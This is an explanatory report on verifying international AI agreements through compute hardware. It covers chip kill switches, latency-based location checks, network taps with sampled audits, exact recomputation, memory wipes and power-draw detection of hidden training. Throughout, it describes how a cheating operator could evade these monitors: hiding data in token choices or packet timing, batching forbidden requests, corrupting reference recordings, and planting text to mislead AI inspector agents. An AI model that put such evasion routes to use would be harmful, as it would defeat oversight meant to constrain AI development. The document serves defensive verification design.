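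Suppose that each body has a 1 per cent chance of accidentally failing to sign in any given week. If all three must sign, the chance of an unintended halt is:

*1 − 0.99³ ≈ 3 per cent a week*

That would mean about three accidental halts every two years. If any two signatures are enough, a halt requires two failures in the same week:

*3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.03 per cent a week*

The world would then have an accidental halt about once in 64 years.

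In a real emergency, however, requiring all three signatures is safer. If each body has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly signing, through bribery or bad judgement, the chance that the chips keep running is 0.1 per cent when all three must sign and 2.8 per cent when two are enough. These figures assume that the bodies fail independently, but a war or a shared computer fault could affect all of them at once.

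Buterin's choice makes sense if the worst outcome is a failure to stop. But it also lets any one body threaten, every week, to stop the world's AI chips unless it gets what it wants. Governments would also probably not tolerate frequent accidental halts once hospitals and banks depended on those chips. A two-of-three rule therefore seems more likely to stay in force long enough to be useful. Petrie mentions requiring two thirds of approved regulators to sign, to protect against the theft of one regulator's key.

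### Stopping everyone or no one

Because the weekly message contains no chip ID, the signing bodies cannot use it against a particular country, company or political opponent. Anyone they tried to exclude could copy the signatures from somebody else, so they could halt one person's chips only by halting everyone's. Buterin also values this property because it makes military exemptions difficult. It would reduce much of the fear that rule-checking hardware could enforce oppressive rules, since the signers could decide only whether all the chips keep running.

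But it also protects offenders. If inspectors found a company running a dangerous model on 50,000 chips, the signing bodies could not stop the company without stopping every other industrial user. They would do that only in an extreme emergency, so the company could expect to avoid being shut down this way for anything less. Under Petrie's scheme the regulator could refuse to renew the company's licences, but it could do the same to a newspaper that criticised the government. Petrie also suggests using separate keys for different batches of chips, which limits the damage from a stolen key but would still allow authorities to single out whoever bought a batch.

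A soft pause would therefore still need ordinary law to deal with individual offenders. For example, a court could order a company to unplug its chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that outsiders could confirm the chips were unplugged from power use or inspections. Cutting power to a whole building is easier to check, but it also stops any unrelated computing there.

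### Timing a chip's reply

Of the eight AI treaty proposals examined in *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), seven included a register of chip locations, four included kill switches and three included firmware licensing. Inspectors can check a register in person, but visits are expensive and sometimes fail. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a US indictment that accuses three men linked to the server maker Super Micro of conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The alleged scheme used non-working replica servers with serial-number stickers to deceive inspectors.

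A dummy server cannot sign a message with a real chip's secret key, which is the basis of a remote location check. A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it and sends it back, and the landmark times the reply. Nobody can prepare the reply in advance, because the number is new each time. Light travels about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre, and the signal has to make the journey twice:

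*maximum distance in km = round-trip time in milliseconds × 200 ÷ 2*

If the signal travels through fibre, a reply after 10 milliseconds places the chip within 1,000 km of the landmark. The limit rises to 1,500 km if the signal could travel by radio, which is faster through air than light is through fibre. The chip is usually much closer than the maximum, because cables do not run in straight lines and network equipment adds delay.

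The chip's owner can delay a reply but cannot make it travel faster than light, so the test can prove that a chip is near a landmark but not that it is far away. For example, a chip that answers a landmark in Singapore within 10 milliseconds cannot be in mainland China, which is more than 2,000 km away. If the reply takes 60 milliseconds, the chip might be in China or in Singapore on a slow connection. A sensible rule would require owners to prove that their chips are in a permitted area, and would treat a slow reply as a reason to investigate. The rule is harder to apply near a border. Hanoi is less than 150 km from China, so a chip there would have to answer a local landmark in little more than a millisecond to rule China out.

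*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) reports a test on real chips in which measurements from 167 landmarks placed an Nvidia V100 within 270 km of its declared site and rejected all 11 decoys. The researchers located a newer B200 to within 44 km. The method can therefore work when the operator cooperates. A dishonest operator might have a device near the landmark answer for a chip elsewhere, since timing alone shows only where the reply came from. The paper proposes tying each reply to tiny timing differences inside the individual chip, which work like a fingerprint. Better protection for the chip's secret key would also help.

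Avellar and Grunewald rate timing checks as highly effective and not invasive, though still new to export enforcement. They would run the checks continuously and send inspectors when a result looked wrong. The checks give little information about chips in transit or in a warehouse, so smugglers have time to divert the chips before anyone switches them on.

A location check can also disclose very little. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a flexHEG could measure its own position and report only that it was in an allowed area. If the landmark does the measuring, the device could delay its replies until they were just fast enough to prove it was in that area. An overseer would learn which country the chip was in, but not which building. Neither method shows who is using the chip or for what.

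### Nvidia's location software

Nvidia already offers software called Fleet Intelligence that can locate its chips. NVIDIA (2026) presented it in May as a tool for monitoring and optimising large groups of processors. The customer installs a program that sends data to a dashboard on Nvidia's cloud platform. *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* (Tom's Hardware) reports that Nvidia's software estimates location from network delays and readings from the chips, and that Nvidia does not automatically receive location data from every customer.

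Nvidia's monitoring software collects much more data than a location check requires. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, lists power use, temperature, memory traffic and how busy each chip is. The software cannot disable a chip, and Nvidia says that the code is open source and that customers can audit it. Jacobs thought the software unlikely to do much against smuggling, because operators could decline to install it.

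Nvidia has since made the software harder to decline. It first required it from South-East Asian cloud companies that wanted official partner status. On 30 November 2026 it extended the requirement to all "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in AI computing) outside the United States. According to Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony*, the aim is to let these customers verify the identity and location of their chips for US government audits. The software covered more than 100,000 data-centre chips at the time. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia has not disclosed any penalties for companies that do not comply.

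Location tracking is in commercial use, unlike licensing or off-switches. But a smuggler has no reason to install the tracking program, and Nvidia can change its customers' terms without legislative approval.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require some of these mechanisms by law. Lawmakers introduced it in May 2025 to stop advanced American chips from reaching China through other countries. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House select committee on China, argued that China's AI industry depends heavily on American technology and illicit purchases, as Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 42 votes to none in March 2026.

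The committee's version of the bill does not compel companies to add location tracking or remote shut-off, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화*. It allows existing business practices to count as security mechanisms, and the Commerce Department could waive some rules that would harm American competitiveness. The bill's text, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), gives the department up to a year to require a mechanism for exported chips, such as timed location checks or periodic inspections. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that "periodic" does not mean "random", and that an operator with notice could hide the evidence. The replica servers in the Super Micro case make this a strong objection.

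The bill is close to becoming law but has not yet passed. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on 3 December the last lawmaker whose approval it needed agreed to include it in the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. Eastland describes the measure as requiring either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad, so companies may still be able to comply without a timing check.

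### The dispute over kill switches and backdoors

China objected to such controls well before the bill reached this stage. On 31 July 2025 its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking in exported chips. It published no technical evidence of a backdoor, and Nvidia denied one existed.

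A few days later Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, argued in a blog post that a built-in kill switch or backdoor would give hackers and hostile states a permanent weakness to exploit in chips that hospitals and banks rely on, and would damage trust in American technology. He cited the Clipper chip, a 1990s US scheme for government access to encrypted calls, as a warning. He accepted features such as remotely wiping a lost phone, because the owner chooses and controls them. Fleet Intelligence is consistent with that reasoning, since the customer installs it and it cannot switch anything off.

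Supporters of these controls have several replies:

- **Security:** In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie makes it an explicit requirement that nobody can use the security blocks to steal data, alter computations or stop legitimate use. Several parties would have to cooperate to sign a licence, and auditors would examine the design and a sample of finished chips.
- **Trade:** O'Gara and colleagues, in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, argue that reliable location checks could let companies keep selling to countries that might otherwise face export bans.
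- **Imperfection:** *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which recommends both location checks and licensing, says that they are not meant to be perfectly secure. They would be worthwhile if they reduced the number of smuggled chips that work.

The security reply is only partly convincing. Storing no secrets on the chip protects against someone who takes it apart, but an attacker who disabled the licensing service for long enough could stop every chip that depended on it. Location checks avoid this risk because a failed check can lead to an inquiry rather than a shutdown. Nvidia's warning about kill switches is therefore a weak argument against location checks.

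In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, later said that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could meet the requirements. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays an MIT Technology Review interview.

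China's concern is harder to answer, because a chip that needs an American signature gives the United States power over its owner even if nobody hacks the chip. Buterin similarly criticises export controls for assuming that "we trust our side, but not the other side". His scheme would put every country under the same weekly rule. China might find that more acceptable than an American licence, but the United States would have to let international bodies switch off its own chips too.

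## Fingerprinting data-centre traffic and auditing samples

Licences and location checks rely on circuits or firmware inside the chip, which a foreign buyer has little reason to trust. Another approach leaves the chips unchanged and records traffic on the data centre's cables. A network tap, a device that copies or fingerprints the data in a cable, would send an outside verifier a hash of everything that enters or leaves the data centre. The operator would keep the data and later have to produce random samples of it for checking.

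Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) designed the tap and presented it at the International Conference on Machine Learning in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*. Naci Cankaya described the rest of the system, including the room where the checking happens, in *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, the working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The system is meant for an agreement between rival states such as the United States and China. Its design therefore assumes that each side is a government working with all its companies, and that each side would cheat or spy if it could do so unnoticed.

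### One request, from cable to verdict

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to summarise a contract, and the chatbot runs in a data centre that takes part in the scheme.

1. The request arrives encrypted. The data centre decrypts it at the entrance and passes it through the tap, which hashes the data in groups of packets (the small units in which networks carry data). The tap does not interpret the data, so one hash may cover part of the contract, part of a file transfer and other people's requests.
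2. The model's summary leaves through the same tap, which hashes that as well.
3. The hashes travel to the verifier along a separate fibre. The data centre's operator, who is the prover, receives a copy and checks that the tap has sent nothing else.
4. The prover stores the readable data and writes a manifest, a list stating which hashes belong to which piece of work.
5. Weeks later, the verifier picks some hashes at random, including one that covers the contract, and sends its choice to an isolated room inside the data centre.
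6. The prover feeds the matching data to the computers in that room, which hash it again to confirm that nobody has altered it.
7. The computers run the declared model on the request and check that it produces the same summary. Software then checks that the model is on the approved list and that the request was not for a forbidden use.
8. If the computers agree, a verdict leaves the room. When nothing is wrong, it might contain only the hashes that the verifier chose.

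If the prover cannot produce data that matches a hash, it fails the audit outright. If the summary comes out differently, or the computers produce different results, the two sides have to investigate.

The verifier never sees the contract, though software reads it if it falls into the sample. However, the verifier might guess the traffic behind some hashes. A commitment normally includes a secret random number to prevent this, but the tap hashes the traffic without adding one. Chatbots often send each token separately, and a typical model has a vocabulary of about 200,000 tokens. If each hash covered one token in a standard wrapper, the verifier could hash all 200,000 possibilities and see which one matched. Cankaya and colleagues suggest sending at least ten tokens at a time, or hashing a hundred packets together.

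Storage is a larger privacy problem. The prover has to keep users' prompts for as long as the agreement requires, which conflicts with arrangements such as OpenAI's zero data retention. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that 100,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, would send out up to 1,260 petabytes a year. They call this a pessimistic upper limit because it includes about 200 bytes of packaging for every token. The hard drives to store this would cost about €22.5 million, which they estimate is less than 1 per cent of the data centre's cost.

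### How many checks are enough

Nobody could afford to rerun everything, so the system relies on sampling. If a fraction *f* of the records breaks the rules, a single random check misses with probability 1 − *f*, and *n* checks all miss with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ. Therefore:

*chance of catching at least one violation = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ*

If 1 per cent of the records break the rules, 300 checks give:

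*1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95 per cent*

| Number of checks | If 1% of records break the rules | If 0.1% do | If 0.01% do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% | 1% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% | 3% |
| 1,000 | over 99.99% | 63% | 10% |
| 3,000 | almost 100% | 95% | 26% |

The formula does not include the total number of records. As long as the sample is a small fraction of the records, 300 checks give the same assurance about a billion records as about a million, so auditing a huge data centre need not cost much more than auditing a modest one.

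But sampling is almost useless for detecting rare violations. If one request in a million asks for help with a biological weapon, checking 300 requests at random has a 0.03 per cent chance of finding one. Sampling can detect a company that regularly runs a forbidden model, but stopping a single dangerous use requires a gate that checks every request before it runs.

The formula also holds only if checking a record always reveals any violation in it. If the screening software detects only half of violations, the chance of finding at least one with 300 checks and a 1 per cent violation rate falls from 95 to 78 per cent. The verifier must also choose the records unpredictably, and only after the prover has committed to the data.

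Most importantly, the hidden work must have left a record. The verifier draws its sample from the hashes, so it cannot select a job that produced none, however many checks it makes. The 95 per cent figure therefore applies only to recorded traffic, and doesn't cover an undeclared data centre or work inside a declared one whose results never passed through the tap.

### Repeating a computation exactly

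Rerunning the model is not straightforward, because it can give different answers to the same request. Chips round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the result. With three significant digits, for example, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

An AI chip adds thousands of numbers in parallel, in an order that depends on the type of chip, the software, and how many requests it is processing together (the batch size). The order slightly affects how the results are rounded, which can change one word of an answer and then everything that follows. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a large model gave 80 different answers to the same prompt over 1,000 runs, even though it was supposed to pick the most likely token every time. A cheater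 could therefore blame a mismatch on rounding.

One solution is to accept small differences and measure them. A model gives every possible next token a score. The software then adds random noise to the scores and picks the token with the highest total. If the prover shares the seed (the starting number that determines the noise), the verifier can reproduce the noise and calculate, for each token:

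*gap = highest total − total of the token the prover reported*

When the two sides' tokens match, the gap is zero. Karvonen and colleagues found that over 98 per cent matched. The verifier averages the gaps over many tokens to check whether they are larger than rounding alone would produce. After 300 tokens, this test could almost perfectly distinguish the declared model from a version compressed to 4-bit numbers. Subtler changes were harder to detect when the declared model ran on a mixture of chip types. The check takes less computing time than generating the answer, because the verifier can process the finished answer all at once instead of token by token.

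However, any tolerance gives the prover room to hide information in its choice of words. Cankaya and colleagues put this at about 0.1 bits per token, which adds up in a data centre with 200,000 chips:

*0.1 bits × 2,000 tokens per second × 200,000 chips = 40 million bits per second*

At that rate, somebody could smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. This is the worst case, in which every chip is busy and the cheater controls all the answers, but this leak is far larger than any other they expect through the gateway.

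Exact recomputation would remove this freedom. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that most of the apparent randomness is not random at all. In his tests, nearly every model gave identical results, down to the last bit, when he kept the conditions the same. The prover therefore needs to record the following:

- the type of chip
- the exact parameters of the model
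- how it divided the work among chips
- the software versions
- the batch size at each step

Only the batch size changes from moment to moment, and recording it takes one number per step. *Signed but Steerable* (2026) reports a similar pattern in software that turns text into lists of numbers for searching. Repeated runs produced identical numbers, while a different batch size changed them by about one ten-millionth, or by up to 0.03 in one compressed format.

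The verifier may not need the same chips. Cankaya wrote a program that runs on ordinary processors and imitates how several Nvidia chips round numbers. In one test on part of a small language model, it reproduced all 71 million intermediate values exactly. He estimates that about three server processors could do the basic arithmetic for 3,200 checks a day on a model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token. Imitating the rounding would probably need at least ten times as many processors, which is still very few compared with a large data centre.

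With 3,200 independent checks, the verifier would have a 96 per cent chance of catching a prover that misreports 0.1 per cent of its records. But Cankaya's cost estimate assumes that the 3,200 requests come from only 50 batches. If the prover packed its forbidden requests into the same few batches, the verifier would in effect be making only 50 checks, and its chance of catching the prover would fall to 5 per cent. The verifier would do better to choose each request from a different batch.

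The results cover only Nvidia chips, and only running models, not training them. Cankaya tested the imitation program on a simpler type of model than most leading ones, although he expects it to extend to them. One model, Kimi K2 Thinking, gave different results each time because part of its software added numbers in whatever order they arrived. An agreement would have to rule out such software.

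### Getting results past the tap

A company that secretly runs a forbidden job usually needs to get the result out of the data centre. If it sends the result openly, the tap hashes it and the verifier may select it for audit. The company would therefore try to hide the result in parts of the traffic that the audit ignores, such as spare fields in packet headers or the timing of packets. Cankaya and colleagues put the tap in a gateway with an "active warden", a device that overwrites the spare fields and releases packets on a fixed schedule.

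Some header fields must be unpredictable, or outsiders could hijack connections. But whoever chose the random values could hide a message in them. In the proposed solution, each side supplies a device that commits to a random number before seeing the other's. The devices then reveal their numbers, and the gateway combines them into the value the warden uses, so neither side can steer the result.

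A prover could also signal by faking equipment failures, but Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this would carry only about 1,000 bits a day. Radio waves, sound and power lines are more worrying because they bypass the gateway. According to the MIRI paper, holding such leaks below about 1,000 bits a second is much more realistic than eliminating them.

At 1,000 bits a second, smuggling out a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years, but a thousand-word document would take less than a minute. The tap is therefore a much better defence against someone removing a secretly trained model than against a secret job with a short but valuable answer, such as a way to break into an enemy's computers. The gateway also does not limit hidden messages coming in, since users' prompts can contain almost anything.

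### Memory challenges and wipes

Because a short result could leave the data centre unnoticed, the verifier also needs evidence of what happens inside the machines. Compute accounting can also help here, if reruns confirm that the declared work kept the chips fully occupied. But if a data centre is half idle at night, accounting can't rule out a secret job. Such a job has to keep its model and data in memory, so the verifier can look for it by testing what the memory holds.

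In a memory challenge, the verifier asks the prover for the contents of an unpredictable memory location and times the reply. A server reads its own main memory in about 100 nanoseconds, but fetching the same data from another server takes 1,000 to 2,000 nanoseconds. A fast enough reply would show that the data was in the server where the prover claimed to keep it. According to the MIRI paper, nobody appears to have demonstrated this over a data-centre network.

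A memory wipe uses the same idea to show that the prover's memory holds nothing else. The prover fills all its memory with data that the verifier specifies, and the verifier then asks for randomly chosen pieces. If the prover can return any piece on demand, it has no space left for a hidden model. The prover must fill the memory of all connected machines at once, or it could move a hidden model from one to another.

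Sending that much data to a single rack of servers would take two to three hours. The engineering company Amodo Design has instead tested a method in which the machines generate the data themselves from a short seed, as samdorey describes in *Memory Wipes*. This would seem to let a cheater keep only the seed and regenerate each piece when the verifier asks for it. To prevent this, each piece depends on a long series of earlier hashes, and the verifier sets a deadline. The processor in the test could compute 40.9 million hashes a second. With a deadline of one millisecond, a cheater would have time for:

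*40.9 million × 0.001 = 40,900 hashes*

Regenerating a piece takes at least 65,536 hashes, so the reply would arrive too late.

The company wiped more than 1,900 of the 2,000 megabytes of main memory on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, along with an attached disk. From tests on Nvidia H200 chips, it estimates that wiping one tray of Nvidia's larger GB200 system would take 43 minutes, not counting the disks. With the disks, it could take over 24 hours. The company's test disk was advertised at 4,000 megabytes a second but averaged about 160 over a full write.

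The tray cannot serve users during a wipe, so verifiers could not order one often. A wipe would delete a secret job from the machine's memory but would not reveal that the job had been there. The company expects to leave less than a gigabyte unwiped, mostly for essential software, though even that could hold a small language model.

### Each side trusts only its own computers

The isolated room contains the prover's most valuable secrets, including its models and its customers' data, and the verifier's equipment has to process them. A chip that both sides trusted would solve the problem, but the MIRI paper expresses doubt that anyone could build one. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by changing the chemical treatment of its silicon. This leaves the circuit layout unchanged, and even an electron microscope would be unlikely to reveal the sabotage. Nuclear arms-control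 researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

In the MIRI design, each side trusts only its own computers. The room contains at least three, one trusted by each side and one by a third party, with hardware and software from different suppliers. All three receive the same data and process it separately, and a verdict leaves the room only if they agree. To force a false verdict, an attacker would have to compromise all three in the same way.

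The parts that both sides must trust contain no processors. An optical splitter, made by fusing glass fibres, divides a beam of light so both sides receive the same signal. A one-way link has a laser at one end and only a light sensor at the other, so the verifier can send its choice of hashes into the room without creating a path for secrets to leave. Inspectors can examine these parts under a microscope or take them to a laboratory.

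The verifier's devices might still hide information in the exact timing or colour of the light they send. To remove any such information, the prover receives each outgoing message and resends it with its own equipment. A splitter then returns a copy to the verifier's device, which checks that the prover has not changed the message.

Rerunning a large model may also require fast AI chips that neither side can fully inspect. A small trusted computer would send such a chip the request but withhold the prover's declared answer, so a sabotaged chip would have to run the model instead of repeating that answer.

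The room would still be a tempting target. Leaking even a few bits could matter, and the MIRI paper allows almost no leakage to the verifier. The verifier's computer could leak one bit by deliberately disagreeing with the others, because this would prevent a verdict and the verifier would notice its absence. The two sides would therefore have to agree in advance how many such faults to accept before treating them as suspicious.

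### Who decides what to look for

The two sides could change the screening software at any time without replacing hardware. Unlike checking a model against an approved list, deciding whether a conversation amounts to forbidden use takes judgement, so the MIRI paper suggests AI "inspector agents". One experimental agent it cites reads private files and can answer only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". Such an agent might make mistakes, and a cheater could plant text in a conversation to mislead it.

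The verifier can re-examine old records with better software, so a cheater has to evade both today's screening and any method researchers invent while the records exist. This also gives users reason to worry, because the two governments could later agree to search old conversations for content that was legal when it was written. Requiring both sides' signatures on new software would stop either government from making that change alone, but the users whose conversations are archived would have no say, just as they would have none over the rules in a flexHEG.

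### Covert adversaries and honest malfunctions

The system does not have to make cheating impossible. It is designed for what cryptographers call a covert adversary, one who will cheat only if the chance of discovery is low enough. Such an adversary is deterred if:

*chance of discovery × cost of discovery > gain from cheating*

If a country stood to lose 20 times as much from exposure as it hoped to gain from cheating, even a 6 per cent chance of discovery would be enough to deter it. This makes defence much easier than in ordinary computer security, where an attacker can keep trying until something works. A covert adversary fails if the verifier catches it even once.

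The assumption is reasonable for a country that values the agreement and would suffer if it collapsed. It is weaker if cheating could bring a decisive military advantage, because any later penalty might be too small to deter it. The penalty also has to arrive in time, as a note in the online version of the MIRI paper points out. An audit that exposes a secret project a year after it has succeeded may deter nobody. The taps cannot stop a country from openly breaking the agreement, although they would make the break obvious.

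A check can fail because the prover cheated, because a cosmic ray flipped a bit in memory, or because the screening software misjudged an unusual case, and the verifier cannot tell which from the failure alone. If the verifier accepts every excuse, cheaters will claim that their equipment malfunctioned, but if it accepts none, false accusations will soon destroy the agreement. The MIRI paper mentions the mistaken intelligence about Iraqi weapons of mass destruction as a warning against acting on ambiguous evidence.

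More checks make this problem worse, because the sampling formula applies to honest errors too. Suppose one honest record in a thousand fails to match because of a fault. An audit of 300 records would then have a 26 per cent chance of raising at least one false alarm, and an audit of 3,000 would have a 95 per cent chance. To catch rare cheating, the two sides would therefore first have to make honest errors much rarer than the cheating.

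The MIRI paper recommends long testing to learn which faults are common, followed by an agreed procedure in which the prover discloses more and more until the cause is clear. It leaves the details to negotiators, which is a serious gap because a state facing an accusation would want to disclose as little as possible.

### Cost, guards and prototypes

The MIRI paper predicts that governments and companies will accept the system only if it costs less than 10 per cent as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 per cent. It also sets a target of installing the system within weeks or months, so it favours parts already on sale. These figures are targets, and nobody has yet priced a complete system.

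The system would also need a lot of physical security, because a single unmonitored cable could defeat the taps. The verifier would have to know who entered the data centre and which devices they touched. Cameras, sensors or guards would watch the taps and the perimeter, and other sensors would detect suspicious radio signals and sound. The design therefore spares users from centralised surveillance partly by closely monitoring the people who work in data centres. Inspectors would also examine random samples of the optical parts. Since an inspector could be a spy, the prover might insist on teams from different backgrounds whose members would watch each other.

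In mid-2026 the full system existed only as a design. Cankaya and colleagues had only simulated their gateway in software, at about 39 million bits a second. A typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 billion, roughly 2,500 times as much. Similar hardware does exist. The German stock exchange uses 60 specialised devices to capture and time-stamp its network traffic, and researchers at Rice University built an active warden from a reprogrammed network switch. But nobody had built a warden with its rules fixed in circuitry, which would be harder to hack.

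Cankaya and colleagues think that a small engineering team could build a demonstration gateway in a few months, and that the parts would cost less than the engineers' time. One AI server, one gateway and one server for the audits would be enough for a first test. Specialists would then have to attack the gateway, because it could pass traffic correctly and still fail to stop a cheater.

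## Reading workloads from electrical power

A network tap misses any job whose results never pass through it, but every job draws electricity. A verifier can clamp a sensor around a chip's power cable and measure the magnetic field that the current produces. The sensor does not capture prompts, code or results, and the operator cannot fake its readings with software. To produce misleading readings, an operator has to change the work itself or the equipment that delivers the power.

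### Why training and serving look different

Training a language model repeats three operations. In the forward pass, the model makes predictions. In the backward pass, the chip calculates how each parameter should change. The optimiser update then makes those changes. Serving users needs only forward passes. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) notes that a backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, so training uses about three times as much energy per token as serving does.

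The pattern of a chip's power use over time is more useful for identifying its workload than total energy. Total energy can't identify the workload, because a chip that serves three times as many tokens would use about as much. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, found that the optimiser update is the clearest sign of training. Memory speed probably limits this part of the step, so the chip briefly draws noticeably less current. When many chips train one model together, they also stop computing about once a second to exchange results, and their power falls by roughly 30 per cent.

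Serving a model alternates between reading prompts (prefill), which is limited mainly by arithmetic speed, and generating answers token by token (decode), which is limited mainly by memory speed. Requests arrive and finish at irregular times, so the power draw from serving many users usually has no regular pattern.

### Recognising training on one chip

Gargiulo and Kulp tested whether software could recognise these patterns on an Nvidia H200. Amodo Design, which also tested the memory wipes, provided the chip through its Side Channel Cloud, a set of AI chips fitted with sensors for security research. The sensor was a Rogowski coil, a flexible loop around the chip's power cables, and an oscilloscope recorded its output about 10 million times a second.

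Researchers made 930 five-second power recordings of 17 language models and 25 other workloads. Their software distinguished training, serving and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, even for models it had not encountered. They then made 680 recordings of training disguised as serving, using four methods that slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent. They tested the software on each disguise after it had learned from the other three. It detected at least 99 per cent of the training under three of the disguises and 48 to 88 per cent under the fourth. Adding a test for the optimiser update raised the rate for the fourth to at least 98 per cent.

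Rahman and Tajdari detected AI training from readings that Nvidia chips already report once a second, such as power, temperature and memory use. Their software was 98.2 per cent accurate across nine types of chip, though it wrongly flagged about 3 per cent of the intervals without training. The method needs no extra sensor, but the readings pass through software that the operator controls, so a dishonest operator could replay old readings from permitted work. The method therefore depends on tamper-resistant hardware that does not yet exist.

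### Checking a declaration against past recordings

Software trained on examples of forbidden work may fail when the chip is different or the work is disguised in a new way. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes an alternative, which is to record the permitted work on the operator's own chip and later flag anything that looks different. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tested this in November on an H200 in Amodo Design's equipment. He sampled the current 199,808 times a second and collected 23.4 hours of recordings of a small language model with 168 million parameters.

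The declared work was prefill, decode and idling. Kimpson compared it with openly run training, five kinds of disguised training, and non-AI work such as multiplying matrices. The check worked as follows:

1. Software learned the pattern of the declared work from one set of recordings.
2. It gave each five-second window a score for how unlike that pattern it was.
3. Separate recordings of declared work set the threshold, at the score that 5 per cent of their windows exceeded.
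4. An alarm began when three of five consecutive windows exceeded the threshold.

The software had never received an example of training, but it flagged at least 99.9 per cent of windows containing disguised training. Kimpson also hid training episodes lasting from 5 seconds to 4 minutes inside workloads declared as serving. The check detected all 188 episodes that he scored, usually within about three seconds. An alarm was already active when 47 of them began, so those detections are weaker evidence.

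The check raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, and it came while the chip was idle. The chip was active for only 28 minutes of that time, so the true alarm rate during serving could still be as high as six an hour.

### A hundred false alarms

Suppose that a test wrongly flags 1 per cent of honest intervals. In 10,000 honest intervals it would raise:

*10,000 × 0.01 = 100 false alarms*

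If each interval lasts five seconds, one chip would produce about 100 false alarms in 14 hours of work, or seven an hour. If the chip also ran hidden training for 10 intervals in that time and the test caught them all, inspectors would have 110 alarms to investigate, and only one in 11 would be real. A data centre with 100,000 chips would produce about 720,000 false alarms an hour.

Requiring several flags before raising an alarm should help a great deal. If errors were independent, the chance of wrongly flagging at least three intervals out of five would be about:

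*10 × 0.01³ = 0.00001, or one in 100,000*

However, errors tend to cluster. Every window of honest decode that Kimpson's software wrongly flagged came at the start of a run. His monitor also used overlapping windows, so one disturbance could affect several in a row. An agreement would therefore need false-alarm rates from long recordings of real serving, which nobody has yet published for this method.

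### Corrupting the reference

The recordings of permitted work are the weakest part of Kimpson's method, because the operator controls the chip while the verifier records it. When Kimpson added 18 windows of training, about 90 seconds, to the 28 minutes of recordings that set the threshold, the check missed all the training in the hardest disguised run. It also raised no extra false alarms that might have warned the verifier.

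An accidental mistake can do similar damage. When Kimpson left idling out of both sets of recordings, the alarm was on for 99.97 per cent of idle time, so the mistake was obvious. When he left it out of only the first set, the threshold rose so high that the check raised no alarms and missed all 188 hidden episodes.

Inspectors would therefore have to supervise the recordings. They could also occasionally run known training to check that the monitor flags it. This test would expose the mistake with idling but not the 90 seconds of added training, because openly run training still scored above the raised threshold. To catch the added training, inspectors would need test cases that resemble declared work much more closely. They would also need recordings from several days, since the monitor wrongly flagged 29 per cent of decode on other days when it used a short reference from one session.

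### From one chip to a data centre

Kimpson's chip is only a limited stand-in for a data centre. He tested one small model, while a large provider may serve many models under changing demand and would have to record every kind of work. He also did not tailor the disguises to evade his detector, as a determined government would. However, training spread across several chips may be easier to recognise. Rahman and Tajdari's software detected at least 99.6 per cent of disguised training on machines with up to eight chips.

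A verifier could instead put one meter on the whole building. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) studied this with simulated power data. In the simulation, one large job used 90 per cent of the AI chips' peak power while eight smaller training jobs ran in the background. The large job was either training or serving, and the verifier had to tell which.

The method looks for the roughly once-a-second rhythm of training. Slow or overheated chips make this rhythm drift, so a search for one fixed frequency soon loses it. The method therefore adapts a technique from sonar and gravitational-wave astronomy, which divides the record into 16-second frames and finds the strongest rhythm that changes only gradually between frames. With the test set to flag 1 per cent of honest five-minute intervals, it detected at least 96 per cent of the intervals with undisguised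 training. The meter needs to take only two readings a second.

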